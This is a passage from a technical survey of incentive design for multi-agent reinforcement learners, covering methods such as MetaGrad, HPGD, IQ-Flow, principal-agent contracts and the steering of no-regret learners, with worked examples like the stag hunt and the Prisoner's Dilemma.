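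Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments in five games, but did not include LIO. DUOS had the best average score of the four methods that played all five. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings but still had the highest overall score, because it reached good outcomes for itself without needing to beat its opponent. It was weaker in Stag Hunt, where it came fifth using a rule trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma. It was also weaker in Coin Game, a grid world where players can take each other's coins, and its rule there amounted to ordinary learning.

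Two copies of DUOS ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds, partly because of how Lee and colleagues trained them. Whenever DUOS met a copy of itself in training, each copy received the average of their two rewards, so neither could gain at the other's expense. Against naive learners, DUOS received only its own reward. This difference helped produce what looks like the familiar pattern of exploiting naive learners and cooperating with equals.

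## A central designer that sets incentives for many learners

All the shapers described so far, including LIO, are also players in the game. A central designer, such as a tax authority, a city that charges road tolls or a company that runs a marketplace, takes no ordinary actions and influences the game only through the incentives it sets for the players. Some designers maximise their own profit, while others maximise the recipients' total reward, sometimes with a fairness term added.

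The designer is the leader in a Stackelberg game, because it commits to an incentive scheme before the recipients respond. Let $\eta$ stand for the incentives, $x^*(\eta)$ for the behaviour that the recipients settle into, and $F$ for the designer's objective, with payments subtracted if the designer funds them. A small change in the incentives affects $F$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dF}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \eta} + \Big(\frac{dx^*}{d\eta}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}$$

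The first term is the direct effect, mostly the designer's loss from giving larger rewards for the same behaviour. The second is the designer's gain from changes in the recipients' behaviour. The recipients' response, $dx^*/d\eta$, is hard to find. A designer can differentiate through one learning step, solve for the recipients' equilibrium and differentiate through that, update its incentives while the recipients are still learning, or estimate the response from data.

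### What a short-sighted giver pays

An example with one recipient shows how much this matters. The recipient chooses an effort $x$, which reduces its reward by $x^2/2$. The giver transfers a reward of $p$ to the recipient for each unit of effort, and each unit is worth 10 to the giver. The recipient's net reward is $px - x^2/2$. Its slope in $x$ is $p - x$, which is zero at the best effort, $x = p$.

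A giver that fully anticipates this replaces $x$ with $p$ in its profit, $(10-p)x$, which becomes $(10-p)p$. This profit is largest at $p = 5$, where the giver makes 25 and the recipient nets 12.5.

A giver that ignores how the recipient responds to $p$ treats the recipient's effort $x$ as fixed. The slope of the giver's profit $(10-p)x$ in $p$ is then $-x$, which is negative whenever $x$ is positive. The giver keeps cutting $p$ until it reaches 0, and the recipient's effort and the giver's profit fall to 0 as well.

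Now suppose the giver differentiates through one learning step of size 0.1. The recipient moves from $x$ to $x' = x + 0.1(p-x)$, so one more unit of pay raises $x'$ by only 0.1. The slope of the giver's profit after that step is $-x' + 0.1(10-p)$. Once both sides stop moving, $x' = x = p$, so

$$-p + 0.1(10-p) = 0, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.91$$

and the profit is about $9.09 \times 0.91 \approx 8.3$. Longer training does not help, because this is where the two learners come to rest. The recipient would eventually match a rise in pay unit for unit, but the giver counts only the first tenth of that. (A giver that charges itself for the payments made before the learning step, as LIO does, settles at $p = 1$ with a profit of 9, which is hardly better.)

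If the giver looks $k$ steps ahead, it expects a response of $s = 1 - 0.9^k$ per unit of pay and settles at $p = 10s/(1+s)$.

| Learning steps anticipated | Expected response $s$ | Payment $p$ | Giver's profit | Recipient's net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.91 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 3.94 | 23.9 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 4.68 | 24.9 | 10.9 |
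| All | 1 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |

The recipient loses proportionally more from the giver's short-sightedness than the giver does, but never drops below 0, its baseline without transfers.

The giver in the table maximizes its own profit. The combined gain of both sides, $10x - x^2/2$, is largest at $x = 10$, which requires a payment of 10 per unit and leaves the giver with nothing. A designer maximizing the combined gain would therefore pay twice as much per unit as one maximizing profit, even if both predict the recipient perfectly. Giving every recipient the group's average reward would produce too little effort. In a group of ten, a recipient would get back only 1 of the 10 that each unit of its effort is worth, so it would choose an effort of 1 instead of 10.

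### Differentiating through one learning step

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MetaGrad, a counterpart of LIO in which a central designer sets the incentives. The designer is a neural network that takes in the game state and all the agents' actions, and outputs incentives. Like LIO, MetaGrad differentiates through each agent's policy update and evaluates the result on the following episode. To save time, it reuses that episode as training data for the agents' next update.

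As with LIO, the designer needs access to the agents' policies or to models that imitate them. Yang and colleagues also assume that each agent's reward is a differentiable function of the incentive, as it is with a toll or a bracketed income tax.

They first tested MetaGrad in larger versions of Escape Room, the game of the lever and the door. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the designer's best possible score is about 26. Three agents collect 30 in total, two lose 1 each, and the designer pays those two slightly more than 1 each. MetaGrad reached this score, and it also reached the best possible score of about 40 with ten agents and five needed at the lever. It learned to pay the agents that pulled the lever and to stop paying those that left. One-step anticipation did not cause the underpayment seen in the effort example, probably because payments totaling only about 2 make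 rewards of 30 possible.

A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed in seven of its eight runs. As with the methods compared with LIO, it failed because the effect of an incentive appears only in later episodes. The one successful run used the same random seed as the search for the designer's settings. In two-player Cleanup, MetaGrad got one agent to clean while the other picked apples, and the ordinary designer again failed.

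The largest test was Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy in which agents with different skills collect resources, trade them and build houses for coins. The designer sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents, so the taxes move coins between agents without creating new ones. The designer tries to maximize productivity multiplied by an index of equality.

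Over four runs, MetaGrad scored higher than both the ordinary designer and the US federal tax schedule. Incomes were less equal under MetaGrad than under the federal schedule, but the less skilled agents earned more, before and after redistribution, because they sold more resources to the builders. The ordinary designer came closer to MetaGrad here than in Escape Room. Agents in this economy earn something at any tax rate, so even a designer that ignores their learning gets some feedback.

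In one run in a complicated setting, MetaGrad was short-sighted in the same way as the giver that settled at 0.91, because it accounted for only the first part of the agents' response. The agents had already learned to work in an untaxed market when MetaGrad began to tax them. By episode 1,300 it had found taxes that made incomes almost equal, and its score peaked. The skilled agents then had little reason to work, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. MetaGrad changed its rates, and productivity recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000. Yang and colleagues explain that taxes do not immediately affect productivity, so the designer could at first raise its score just by levelling incomes.

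### Solving for equilibrium while the game is still moving

A designer could avoid this error by using the response that recipients will eventually make. Let $v$ collect the slopes of the recipients' rewards, each with respect to that recipient's own action. At an equilibrium with no action at its limit, all these slopes are zero. They must stay zero when the incentives change slightly, which gives

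$$\frac{dx^*}{d\eta} = -\Big(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial v}{\partial \eta}$$

In the effort example $v = p - x$, so the response is $-(-1)^{-1}\times 1 = 1$, as it should be.

The formula is more useful when recipients affect one another. Suppose two recipients get in each other's way, so that each one's cost rises by half the product of their efforts. Each then prefers $x = p - x_{\text{other}}/2$, and in equilibrium both choose $p/1.5$. One more unit of pay raises each recipient's effort by only two thirds of a unit. A designer that expected a full unit from each would settle on a payment of 6, although the most profitable payment is still 5.

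*Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer and the recipients each move one step at a time. The designer computes the slope by putting the recipients' current behaviour into the equilibrium formula. This avoids the obvious but slow method of waiting for the recipients to reach equilibrium before each change to the incentive.

In the effort example, the designer's estimate of its slope is then $-x + (10-p)$. The true slope is $10 - 2p$, so the estimate is off by $p - x$, which is large while the recipient lags behind the latest payment and vanishes as it catches up. Once both sides stop changing, $x = p$ and the payment is 5. Each side still takes only one step at a time, as with the one-step giver, but the payment reaches the right level because the designer accounts for the recipient's whole response.

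The recipients have to keep up with the designer's changes, so Liu and colleagues make the designer's steps shrink faster than the recipients'. In round $k$, the designer's steps are proportional to $1/k$ and the recipients' to $1/k^{2/3}$. With these step sizes, the expected squared distance between the designer's incentives and the best ones falls at the rate $k^{-2/3}$. If the recipients choose probabilities over a fixed list of actions, the proven rate slows to $k^{-2/7}$. In that case, the method also mixes a little uniformly random play into their behaviour to keep those probabilities away from zero.

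The proof relies on strong assumptions. The game must have a single, strongly stable equilibrium for every incentive, and the designer's objective, written as a cost, must be strongly convex, which gives it a single best point. Without the second assumption, the method may find only a local optimum. The designer must also know how each recipient's reward slope depends on everyone's actions. For some games with several equilibria, Liu and colleagues assume that recipients' choices are slightly random, which restores a unique prediction.

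They first tested the method by setting emission taxes for 100 competing firms. It needed 813 rounds, compared with 626 and 519 for two methods that solved for equilibrium in every round. But its rounds were so much faster that it finished in 2.1 seconds, while the others took 11.3 and 71.6 seconds. In a second test, they set tolls on 20 roads of the Sioux Falls network. The version without the random mixing failed after a few rounds, and the full method converged fastest with the recommended speeds.

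### Estimating the response from data

Many designers can see what recipients do but not what they want or how they learn. In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) proposed HPGD, a method that uses recorded behaviour to estimate how recipients respond to incentives. "Contextual" means that recipients may have different preferences or face different circumstances, such as the weather. The designer picks one scheme that works well on average across these differences.

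HPGD assumes that each recipient gets a small bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for keeping its actions random. The bonus makes the best policy unique and turns sudden switches into gradual ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start, a recipient with this bonus cooperates with probability

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(p-1)/\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the recipient cooperates 27% of the time for a payment of 0.9 and 73% of the time for 1.1. Without the bonus, it would never cooperate for a payment below 1 and always cooperate for one above 1. A defecting giver does best by paying about 1.20, which gets cooperation 88% of the time.

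The smooth response also has a simple derivative with respect to the incentive. For each action, it is the action's probability times the change in its advantage per unit of incentive, divided by $\lambda$, where the advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one more unit of $p$ raises the reward for cooperating by 1 and the average reward by $\theta$, so the advantage of cooperating rises by $1-\theta$ and the derivative is $\theta(1-\theta)/\lambda$. In longer games, the designer estimates the change in advantage from recorded behaviour by adding up how much the incentive would have changed the reward at each step.

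The designer therefore doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the recipients use. But the recipients must be close to their best policy each time the designer takes a step, so they must do most of their learning between steps. Under these conditions, Thoma and colleagues prove that the designer approaches a point where the slope of its objective is zero, with the expected squared slope falling as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. That point may be a local optimum.

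The Four-Rooms experiment shows how a designer can get stuck at a local optimum. An agent walks through a grid to one of two goals, chosen at random, and the designer can place penalties of up to 0.2 on squares to steer it through a marked square. For one goal, the shortest route already runs through the room with that square, so small penalties are enough. For the other, the designer has to block a corridor, which takes larger penalties in total and helps only once the corridor is fully blocked.

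HPGD found the complete block and scored 0.91. A method that computed exact gradients scored 0.58, and one that compared results before and after small changes scored 0.59. The noise in HPGD's estimates seems to have helped it escape the lower-scoring solution. But Thoma and colleagues chose that setting to show this effect. Across all nine settings tested, HPGD was clearly ahead in two, while the exact-gradient method scored higher than HPGD in five.

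*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) drops any assumption about how the recipients learn. Its designer stores the agents' actions and rewards and uses them to estimate which action would be best for the group, which would be best for an agent under the current incentives, and which would be best for that agent without incentives. It makes these estimates with offline Q-learning, which can evaluate policies that no agent has followed. The designer then adjusts the incentives until the action that is best for the group is also best for each agent. To do this, it differentiates through updates to its own estimates rather than through the agents' updates.

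In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means changing the payoffs until cooperating is better whatever the other player does. IQ-Flow did this in simulations, and also removed the dilemma from repeated versions of Stag Hunt and Chicken. If the three estimates show that an agent would already do the right thing without payment, a penalty term discourages the designer from paying it. But the designer does not deduct the payments from its own reward, so they are minted incentives. In the effort example, a designer with the same goal would pay 10 per unit.

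In the five-agent Escape Room, IQ-Flow reached the best total of 28 faster than MetaGrad did. MetaGrad's 26 is the same outcome after subtracting the payments. With ten agents, IQ-Flow reached the best total of 45, but Guresti and colleagues could not get MetaGrad to work there at all, despite its published success, so that comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched agents trained on a shared reward. MetaGrad came close but also gave the apple picker needless incentives. IQ-Flow's good runs tended to deteriorate late in training, as the agents' policies no longer matched the designer's estimates. To keep training stable, Guresti and colleagues had to reset the agents every 1,000 episodes, which a designer could hardly do to someone else's agents. Once trained, however, the incentives could be frozen, and new agents learned faster and got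 higher returns with them than with a shared reward.

### When a small error in payment flips the choice

Without a bonus for randomness, a recipient that picks from a short list of actions switches abruptly between them as the incentive changes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a giver that offers 1.01 for cooperation gets it and ends up with −1.01. If the giver underestimates how much reward the recipient loses by cooperating and offers 0.99, the recipient defects and the giver gets −2. The giver loses almost the entire gain through an error of 0.02, and it can't predict this drop from the slope of its payoff on either side.

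*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) deals with this problem in games with many steps. In the single-recipient version, the giver sees the outcome of the recipient's action but not the action itself. At every step, the giver offers a contract that lists a non-negative payment for each outcome.

Their algorithm alternates between finding the recipient's best policy while the contracts are fixed and finding better contracts while the recipient's way of responding is fixed. In a game with $T$ steps, it converges after at most $T+1$ rounds. The first round gets the last step right, since nothing comes after it, and each later round gets one earlier step right until the algorithm reaches the start.

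To find better contracts, the giver chooses the action it wants in each state and then looks for the cheapest payments that make this action at least as good for the recipient as any other. Both the cost and the conditions are linear in the payments, so the giver can find these payments with linear programming.

In one example from Ivanov and colleagues, a recipient chooses between a careful action, which costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, and a careless one, which costs nothing and succeeds 10% of the time. A success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the giver. If the giver pays $b$ for a success, the careful action is at least as good for the recipient when $0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b$, which means $b \ge 1$. At $b = 1$ the two actions are equally good for the recipient, and the paper follows the usual convention that it then does what the giver wants. On average, the giver nets 0.5 and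 the recipient 0.1.

At $b = 0.99$ the recipient becomes careless, and the giver's expected profit falls to about 0.06. The giver would have made 0.16 by offering nothing, so paying slightly too little is worse than not paying.

Ivanov and colleagues' remedy is nudging, a small extra payment that keeps the recipient preferring the wanted action even if the estimates are a little off. In the example, each additional 0.01 paid for a success increases the recipient's preference for care by 0.008. If the two actions had more similar success rates, the same margin would require a larger payment. They prove that, with nudging, the giver falls short of the optimum by at most a sum of both sides' estimation errors. The recipient's errors likewise weigh more heavily in this bound when the outcomes of different actions are harder to tell apart.

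In practice the giver often did well without it. Ivanov and colleagues trained contracts on randomly generated games and then tested them on recipients that responded perfectly. The contracts recommended the best action in only about 90% of states, yet the giver's reward was within 1–2% of the optimum. The mistakes were probably in states that the players seldom reached or that mattered little.

The algorithm finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which differs slightly from the Stackelberg solution. Each contract must be the giver's best choice when it is offered, so the giver cannot threaten to act against its own interest later. Ivanov and colleagues show the difference with an example in which the recipient makes the same choice twice. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the giver expects 1 in total and the recipient expects 0.2. If the giver could commit to paying nothing in the second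 round after a failure in the first, it would need to pay only 0.9 for the first success. The giver would then expect 1.04 and the recipient 0.1, but a careful recipient that happened to fail in the first round would lose its chance of further pay.

If the giver can see actions directly, the contract with the smallest transfer exactly makes up for what the recipient gives up. The recipient is then as well off as it would be without the giver, and the giver keeps the whole gain. The recipient gets 0.1 in the example only because the giver cannot tell care from luck.

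The method can also fail to settle if the game has no fixed end. In one example, the giver offers 1.25 for an outcome that usually takes effort. But effort tends to move the recipient into a state where the giver pays nothing, so once the recipient expects the offer to be repeated, it prefers to make no effort and stay where it is. Getting it to make the effort would then take an offer of 1.65, but the outcome is worth only 1.5 to the giver, so the giver withdraws the offer. The recipient then stops expecting the offer, 1.25 looks sufficient again, and the cycle repeats.

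Ivanov and colleagues extended the method to several recipients by requiring that each one prefer the recommended action whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer must then pay each cooperator 1. It spends 2 to raise the joint reward from −4 to −2, so a designer that values its money as much as the players' rewards merely breaks even. In their experiments, the players' rewards count ten times as much as the payments.

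Ivanov and colleagues tested this version in Coin Game, on a 7-by-7 grid where each player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The designer's training used the players' own estimates of how good each action was, which an outsider would not normally have. They then fixed the contracts and trained new players from scratch, without giving the designer access to them. The new players came close to the best possible total and followed the recommendations in 80–90% of states. The payments came to just over 30% of the total reward. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which paid a constant share of the rewards, did much worse because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the contracts needed a form of nudging to work well.

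### Designers that have to learn what recipients want

A designer may also have to learn the recipients' preferences while paying them. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this problem RAID. The designer assumes that each recipient's private cost function is a polynomial, whose unknown coefficients are the recipient's type. The designer knows what behaviour it wants and has to find the payment that produces it.

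Suppose the recipient's cost in the effort example is $cx^2/2$ with $c$ unknown. The recipient then chooses $x = p/c$. The giver's profit is $(10-p)p/c$, and a payment of 5 is still best for any $c$, so a profit-seeking giver doesn't need to learn $c$. But a designer that wants an effort of exactly 5 has to pay $5c$. If it pays 5 and sees an effort of 2.5, it can infer that $c$ is 2 and raise the payment to 10.

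One observation is not enough when the records are noisy and there are more coefficients to estimate. The designer also learns little by repeating the payment it currently believes to be right, because the recipient keeps responding the same way. The RAID algorithm therefore switches between random payments, which reveal how the recipient responds, and the payment calculated from its current estimate. It updates the estimate by least squares and ignores responses at the limits of the recipient's range, since a recipient already at full effort cannot work harder for more pay.

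Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true types even though the random payments become rarer. They measure regret as the sum of squared differences between actual and desired behaviour, and show that over $t$ rounds it grows no faster than $t^{\gamma}\log t$, where the designer can choose any $\gamma$ that is at least 2/3 and less than 1. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, but slowly. With $\gamma = 2/3$, the bound on the average shrinks by a factor of only about five between a thousand rounds and a million. Regret here counts only behaviour, so a designer could have low regret and still spend a great deal on random payments.

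The proof also assumes that recipients respond at once, independently of one another and in their own immediate interest. A recipient that holds back effort to hide its type would distort the estimate. So would a recipient that is still learning, because the designer could mistake a slow response for a high cost. In the original effort example, a recipient that starts from zero effort and takes one learning step of size 0.1 responds to a payment of 5 with an effort of 0.5. A designer that assumed the recipient had finished learning would conclude that $c$ is 10 when it is really 1.

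A planner can get around this by changing the incentives slowly enough for the recipients to catch up. Vasileiou and colleagues describe earlier work by Maheshwari and others in which the recipients learn quickly and the planner adjusts more slowly, based on the difference between each action's cost to the recipient and its cost to society. According to Ivanov and colleagues, *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead treats each possible contract policy like one arm of a slot machine and tries to limit the giver's losses while finding out which policy brings the most reward.

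## Steering learners to a better equilibrium with small payments

If a designer pays players for their behaviour every round, the total cost keeps growing. But some behaviour sustains itself once players have settled into it. When every driver keeps to the right, for example, no driver gains by switching to the left, so nobody has to pay them to keep right. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own action. A game can have several equilibria, and learners may settle on a poor one. The designer might then have to pay learners only to move to a better one.

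The usual example is the stag hunt, which Garcia Segura and colleagues ran with language models. The table shows what one of the two players earns in a simple version.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than half the time, so two learners that start out cautious push each other towards hare. They then earn 0.5 each instead of 1.

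### A promise that costs nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) works out what it costs an outsider to bring about a chosen outcome. The outsider cannot change the rules, fine anybody or forbid an action. It can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the players do, and the players trust it to pay. The paper assumes only that players avoid dominated actions, which are those for which some other action never does worse and sometimes does better.

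In their opening example, two agents each pick a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If they pick the same provider, each earns half as much. The outsider wants them to split up, so it promises to pay agent 1 10 if both pick the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both pick the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one, whatever the other does, so they split up and the outsider owes neither payment.

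The general price of a target outcome $z$ is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\big]$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $z_{-i}$ is what the target prescribes for everyone else. Each term is the most that a player could gain by leaving the target while the others stay. In an equilibrium no player can gain by leaving, so every term is zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the converse also holds, which means that the equilibria are exactly the outcomes an outsider can bring about for free.

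In the stag hunt, the outsider can promise 0.5 to any player who hunts stag while their partner hunts hare. Hunting stag then earns at least as much as hunting hare, and more if the partner also hunts stag. If both players hunt stag, the outsider owes nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that the outsider could still have to pay out on a promise it expected to cost nothing, either because players collude to collect the money or because of a malfunction. In the service example, the agents earn 10 in total by splitting up. If both pick the fast provider, they earn 6 in total plus the promised 10, and could share the 16. The stag hunt promise is too small to make collusion worthwhile, because a stag hunter and a hare hunter would collect only 1 in total, compared with 2 if both hunted stag.

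### Why learners need a bonus as well

A promise of exactly 0.5 may not get a learner to switch from hare to stag. If both players hunt hare, switching to stag would earn 0.5 with the promise, the same as hunting hare. A no-regret learner can hunt hare forever, since it would have gained nothing by switching.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, first posted in 2023, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study what they call the steering problem. A mediator watches learners play the same game for $T$ rounds and may add non-negative payments to their rewards. The mediator knows the game and an upper bound on the learners' regret, but not which learning algorithms they use. It succeeds if, as $T$ grows, the pattern of outcomes approaches the target equilibrium and the average payment per round approaches zero.

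Their solution adds a small bonus, $\alpha$, for playing the target action. In the stag hunt, a stag hunter gets $0.5+\alpha$ if the partner hunts hare and only $\alpha$ if the partner hunts stag. (Zhang and colleagues' general rule uses 1 in place of 0.5, which is enough for any single-move game with payoffs between 0 and 1.) The player's rewards become:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
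|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | $1+\alpha$ | $0.5+\alpha$ |
| Hunt hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hunting stag now earns a learner at least $\alpha$ more than hunting hare, whatever its partner does, so it no longer needs to trust its partner to hunt stag. If the partner hunts hare a fraction $q$ of the time, the mediator pays a stag hunter $\alpha + 0.5q$ per round on average. As both players learn to hunt stag, $q$ falls towards zero and the payment falls towards the bonus $\alpha$.

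The mediator still has to choose the size of the bonus. A small bonus costs little, but it gives the learners little incentive to stop hunting hare quickly. Suppose each learner's total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$, which is typical of good no-regret algorithms. Each round of hunting hare adds at least $\alpha$ to that regret, so a learner can hunt hare in at most $\sqrt{T}/\alpha$ rounds. With $\alpha = T^{-1/4}$, this is at most a $T^{-1/4}$ fraction of the rounds, and the average payment to each player is at most $1.5\,T^{-1/4}$.

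| Rounds $T$ | Bonus $\alpha$ | Largest share of rounds hunting hare | Largest average payment per player | Largest total per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.15 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.047 | 47,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.015 | 1,500,000 |

The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove the same $T^{-1/4}$ rate, for both the payments and the distance from the target, in every single-move game whose target equilibrium involves no randomising.

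### Why a fixed budget runs out

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for a mediator to steer all no-regret learners to a desired equilibrium, and their argument carries over to this stag hunt. Suppose the mediator can spend 10 in total, and both players hunt hare whenever that is an equilibrium under the current offers. To break that equilibrium, the mediator has to offer a player more than 0.5 for hunting stag alone. That player can then hunt stag alone and collect the payment, which the mediator can afford fewer than 20 times. The players hunt hare in all other rounds, and because they depart from an equilibrium so rarely, their average regret still goes to zero.

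This is a worst case. Players like these would return to hare as soon as the offers stopped, even though stag had been earning them twice as much. An ordinary learner, such as one that uses exponential weights, would probably keep hunting stag after the mediator left, because stag would still earn 1 and hare only 0.5. So a fixed budget may well be enough in practice, but the no-regret property alone does not guarantee it.

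The mediator can also use the method to make the players worse off, because the theorem covers every equilibrium in which players don't randomise, including the bad ones. Suppose two learners are hunting stag, and the mediator offers $0.5+\alpha$ to anyone who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag, and $\alpha$ to anyone who hunts hare while the partner does too. Hunting hare then pays at least $\alpha$ more than hunting stag, whatever the partner does. Both players end up with $0.5+\alpha$ instead of the 1 they got without transfers, so each loses almost half its reward even though the mediator only ever gave it money. The mediator's cost per round still shrinks as before.

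### When the mediator sees only the moves that players make

In games with several moves, a strategy includes what a player would do in situations that never come up. If the mediator can see players' whole strategies, the $T^{-1/4}$ rate still holds. Zhang and colleagues again pay each player a bonus for following the target, and they also top up the player's reward to what it would have been if everyone else had followed the target. A further adjustment keeps the payments from going negative, and no payment needs to exceed 3.

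More often, the mediator sees only the path that play took. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a stag hunt for $n$ players. In some rounds, one randomly chosen player hunts alone and earns 0.5 for hare and nothing for stag. In the others, the players hunt in turn, and each earns 1 if nobody chooses hare. Players must choose without knowing which kind of round they are in.

Suppose everyone is hunting hare and the mediator wants one player to switch to stag. If it pays that player for choosing stag alone, it cannot tell whether the others would have chosen hare, so it must keep paying after everyone has switched. The only other useful time to pay is when the player opens a group hunt with stag and the next player chooses hare. That happens at most once in $n(n+1)$ rounds on average, so the payment must exceed $n/2$ to make a difference. With 20 players, it must exceed 10,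 which is ten times the highest payoff in the game. For any fixed cap on payments, there is therefore a game of this kind in which the mediator cannot steer the players to stag.

Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds $T$, in proportion to $T^{1/8}$. The mediator pays each player a small bonus if everyone followed the target, and if anyone strayed, it makes a large payment to each player that did not. The average payment then shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$, although play still approaches the target at the rate $T^{-1/4}$. To cut the bound on the average payment to a tenth, the mediator needs 10,000 times as many rounds when it sees whole strategies, and 100 million times as many when it sees only the path. The large payments also make the mediator more vulnerable to the collusion and malfunctions that Monderer and Tennenholtz worried about.

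### Equilibria that need advice

Some equilibria require players to randomise, and payments alone may not be enough to reach them. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two players earn 1 each if their actions match and lose 1 each if they don't. A third player, who has no choice to make, loses 10 whenever the other two match. The best equilibrium for the three together has the first two choosing their actions by coin toss. But those two would have no regret if they matched every time, and the mediator can stop them from matching only with payments that never shrink to zero.

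The mediator can solve this by tossing the coins itself and privately telling each player what to do. Neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys, so a small bonus for obeying is enough. Obeying is a fixed rule with no randomising, so the earlier theorems apply. Monderer and Tennenholtz had used much the same method, with payments owed only if somebody else disobeys. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to a wide family called Bayes-correlated equilibria, in which the advice can also reveal information the players lack.

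A mediator may not know in advance which equilibrium is best. Zhang and colleagues' mediator can learn this while it steers, at the slower rate of $T^{-1/6}$, if it sees the players' whole strategies. They left open whether a mediator that sees only the path of play could do the same in games with several moves.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows that a mediator can steer learners to a better equilibrium with small payments, even if it doesn't initially know what they want. The mediator learns their preferences by offering payments for actions and observing what they choose. If an action leaves a player 0.3 worse off, the player will mostly choose it when the mediator pays 0.4 for it and rarely when the mediator pays 0.2. The mediator tests one payment above its current estimate and one below, narrows the range, and repeats. It then computes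 the best equilibrium it can reach with move-by-move advice and steers the players towards it. Over $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap between play and that equilibrium shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment as $T^{-1/8}$.

These guarantees depend on an unusual kind of learner. The mediator labels each batch of rounds with a context, and the players must learn separately in each context, starting afresh whenever a new one appears. A learner that carried its behaviour over from one price test to the next could mislead the mediator. The number of tests also grows with the number of combinations of the players' complete plans, which is enormous in all but small games.

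### What happened in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the path-only method on four games: three-player Kuhn poker (a tiny card game), a small version of Battleship, Sheriff (in which a smuggler can bribe an inspector) and Ridesharing (in which two drivers compete for passengers). The players learned with CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm for such games. The mediator computed the best equilibrium beforehand, let the players learn for ten rounds without payments and then began to steer. The best equilibrium was the one with the highest total reward, except in the poker game, where the total is always zero and the mediator favoured player 1.

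Zhang and colleagues adjusted the bonus according to how far the players still were from the target, instead of using the payment sizes from their theorem, which they describe as "very extreme". In most of the cases they tried, a fixed cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the players to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. A higher cap made the players converge faster but cost more.

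This is encouraging about cost, since the cap in the theorem grows without limit. But the players all used the same well-behaved algorithm, while the impossibility proofs rely on learners that are as unhelpful as their regret bounds allow. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well a fixed cap would work with less cooperative learners.

### Gifts that change the odds

Players might still help each other towards the better equilibrium without a mediator. Wang and colleagues, who proved that a funded gift always leaves the giver worse off in a one-shot game, also proved that the option to give does not change the game's equilibria, though the proof does not cover equilibria that involve randomising. Learners still end up at one of the original equilibria, with nobody giving anything, but gifts made during training can affect which one they reach.

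In Wang and colleagues' stag hunt, two players that hunt together earn 2 each, and a player that forages always earns 1. A player that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. The team trained pairs of deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and ran each version 1,024 times, both with gifts of 10 and without gifts.

| Loss from hunting alone | Both hunt, without gifts | Both hunt, with gifts |
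|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most where hunting stag was most dangerous and slightly hurt where it was least dangerous. Even with gifts, the players failed to reach the better equilibrium in more than three quarters of the runs. The mediator's payments make hunting hare a losing choice for as long as they last, whereas gifts leave the bad equilibrium in place. Gifts also helped larger groups less. With four players and a loss of 6, they raised the success rate only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

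Wang and colleagues say gifts help by reducing risk, because a gift cushions the loss from hunting alone. That can't be the whole explanation in a one-shot game, because the partner's gift arrives whether the recipient hunts or forages, so it doesn't change the difference between the two payoffs. The benefit more likely comes from how gifts disturb the learning process, which would make the benefit harder to predict for other learning algorithms.

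### Where payments cannot fade

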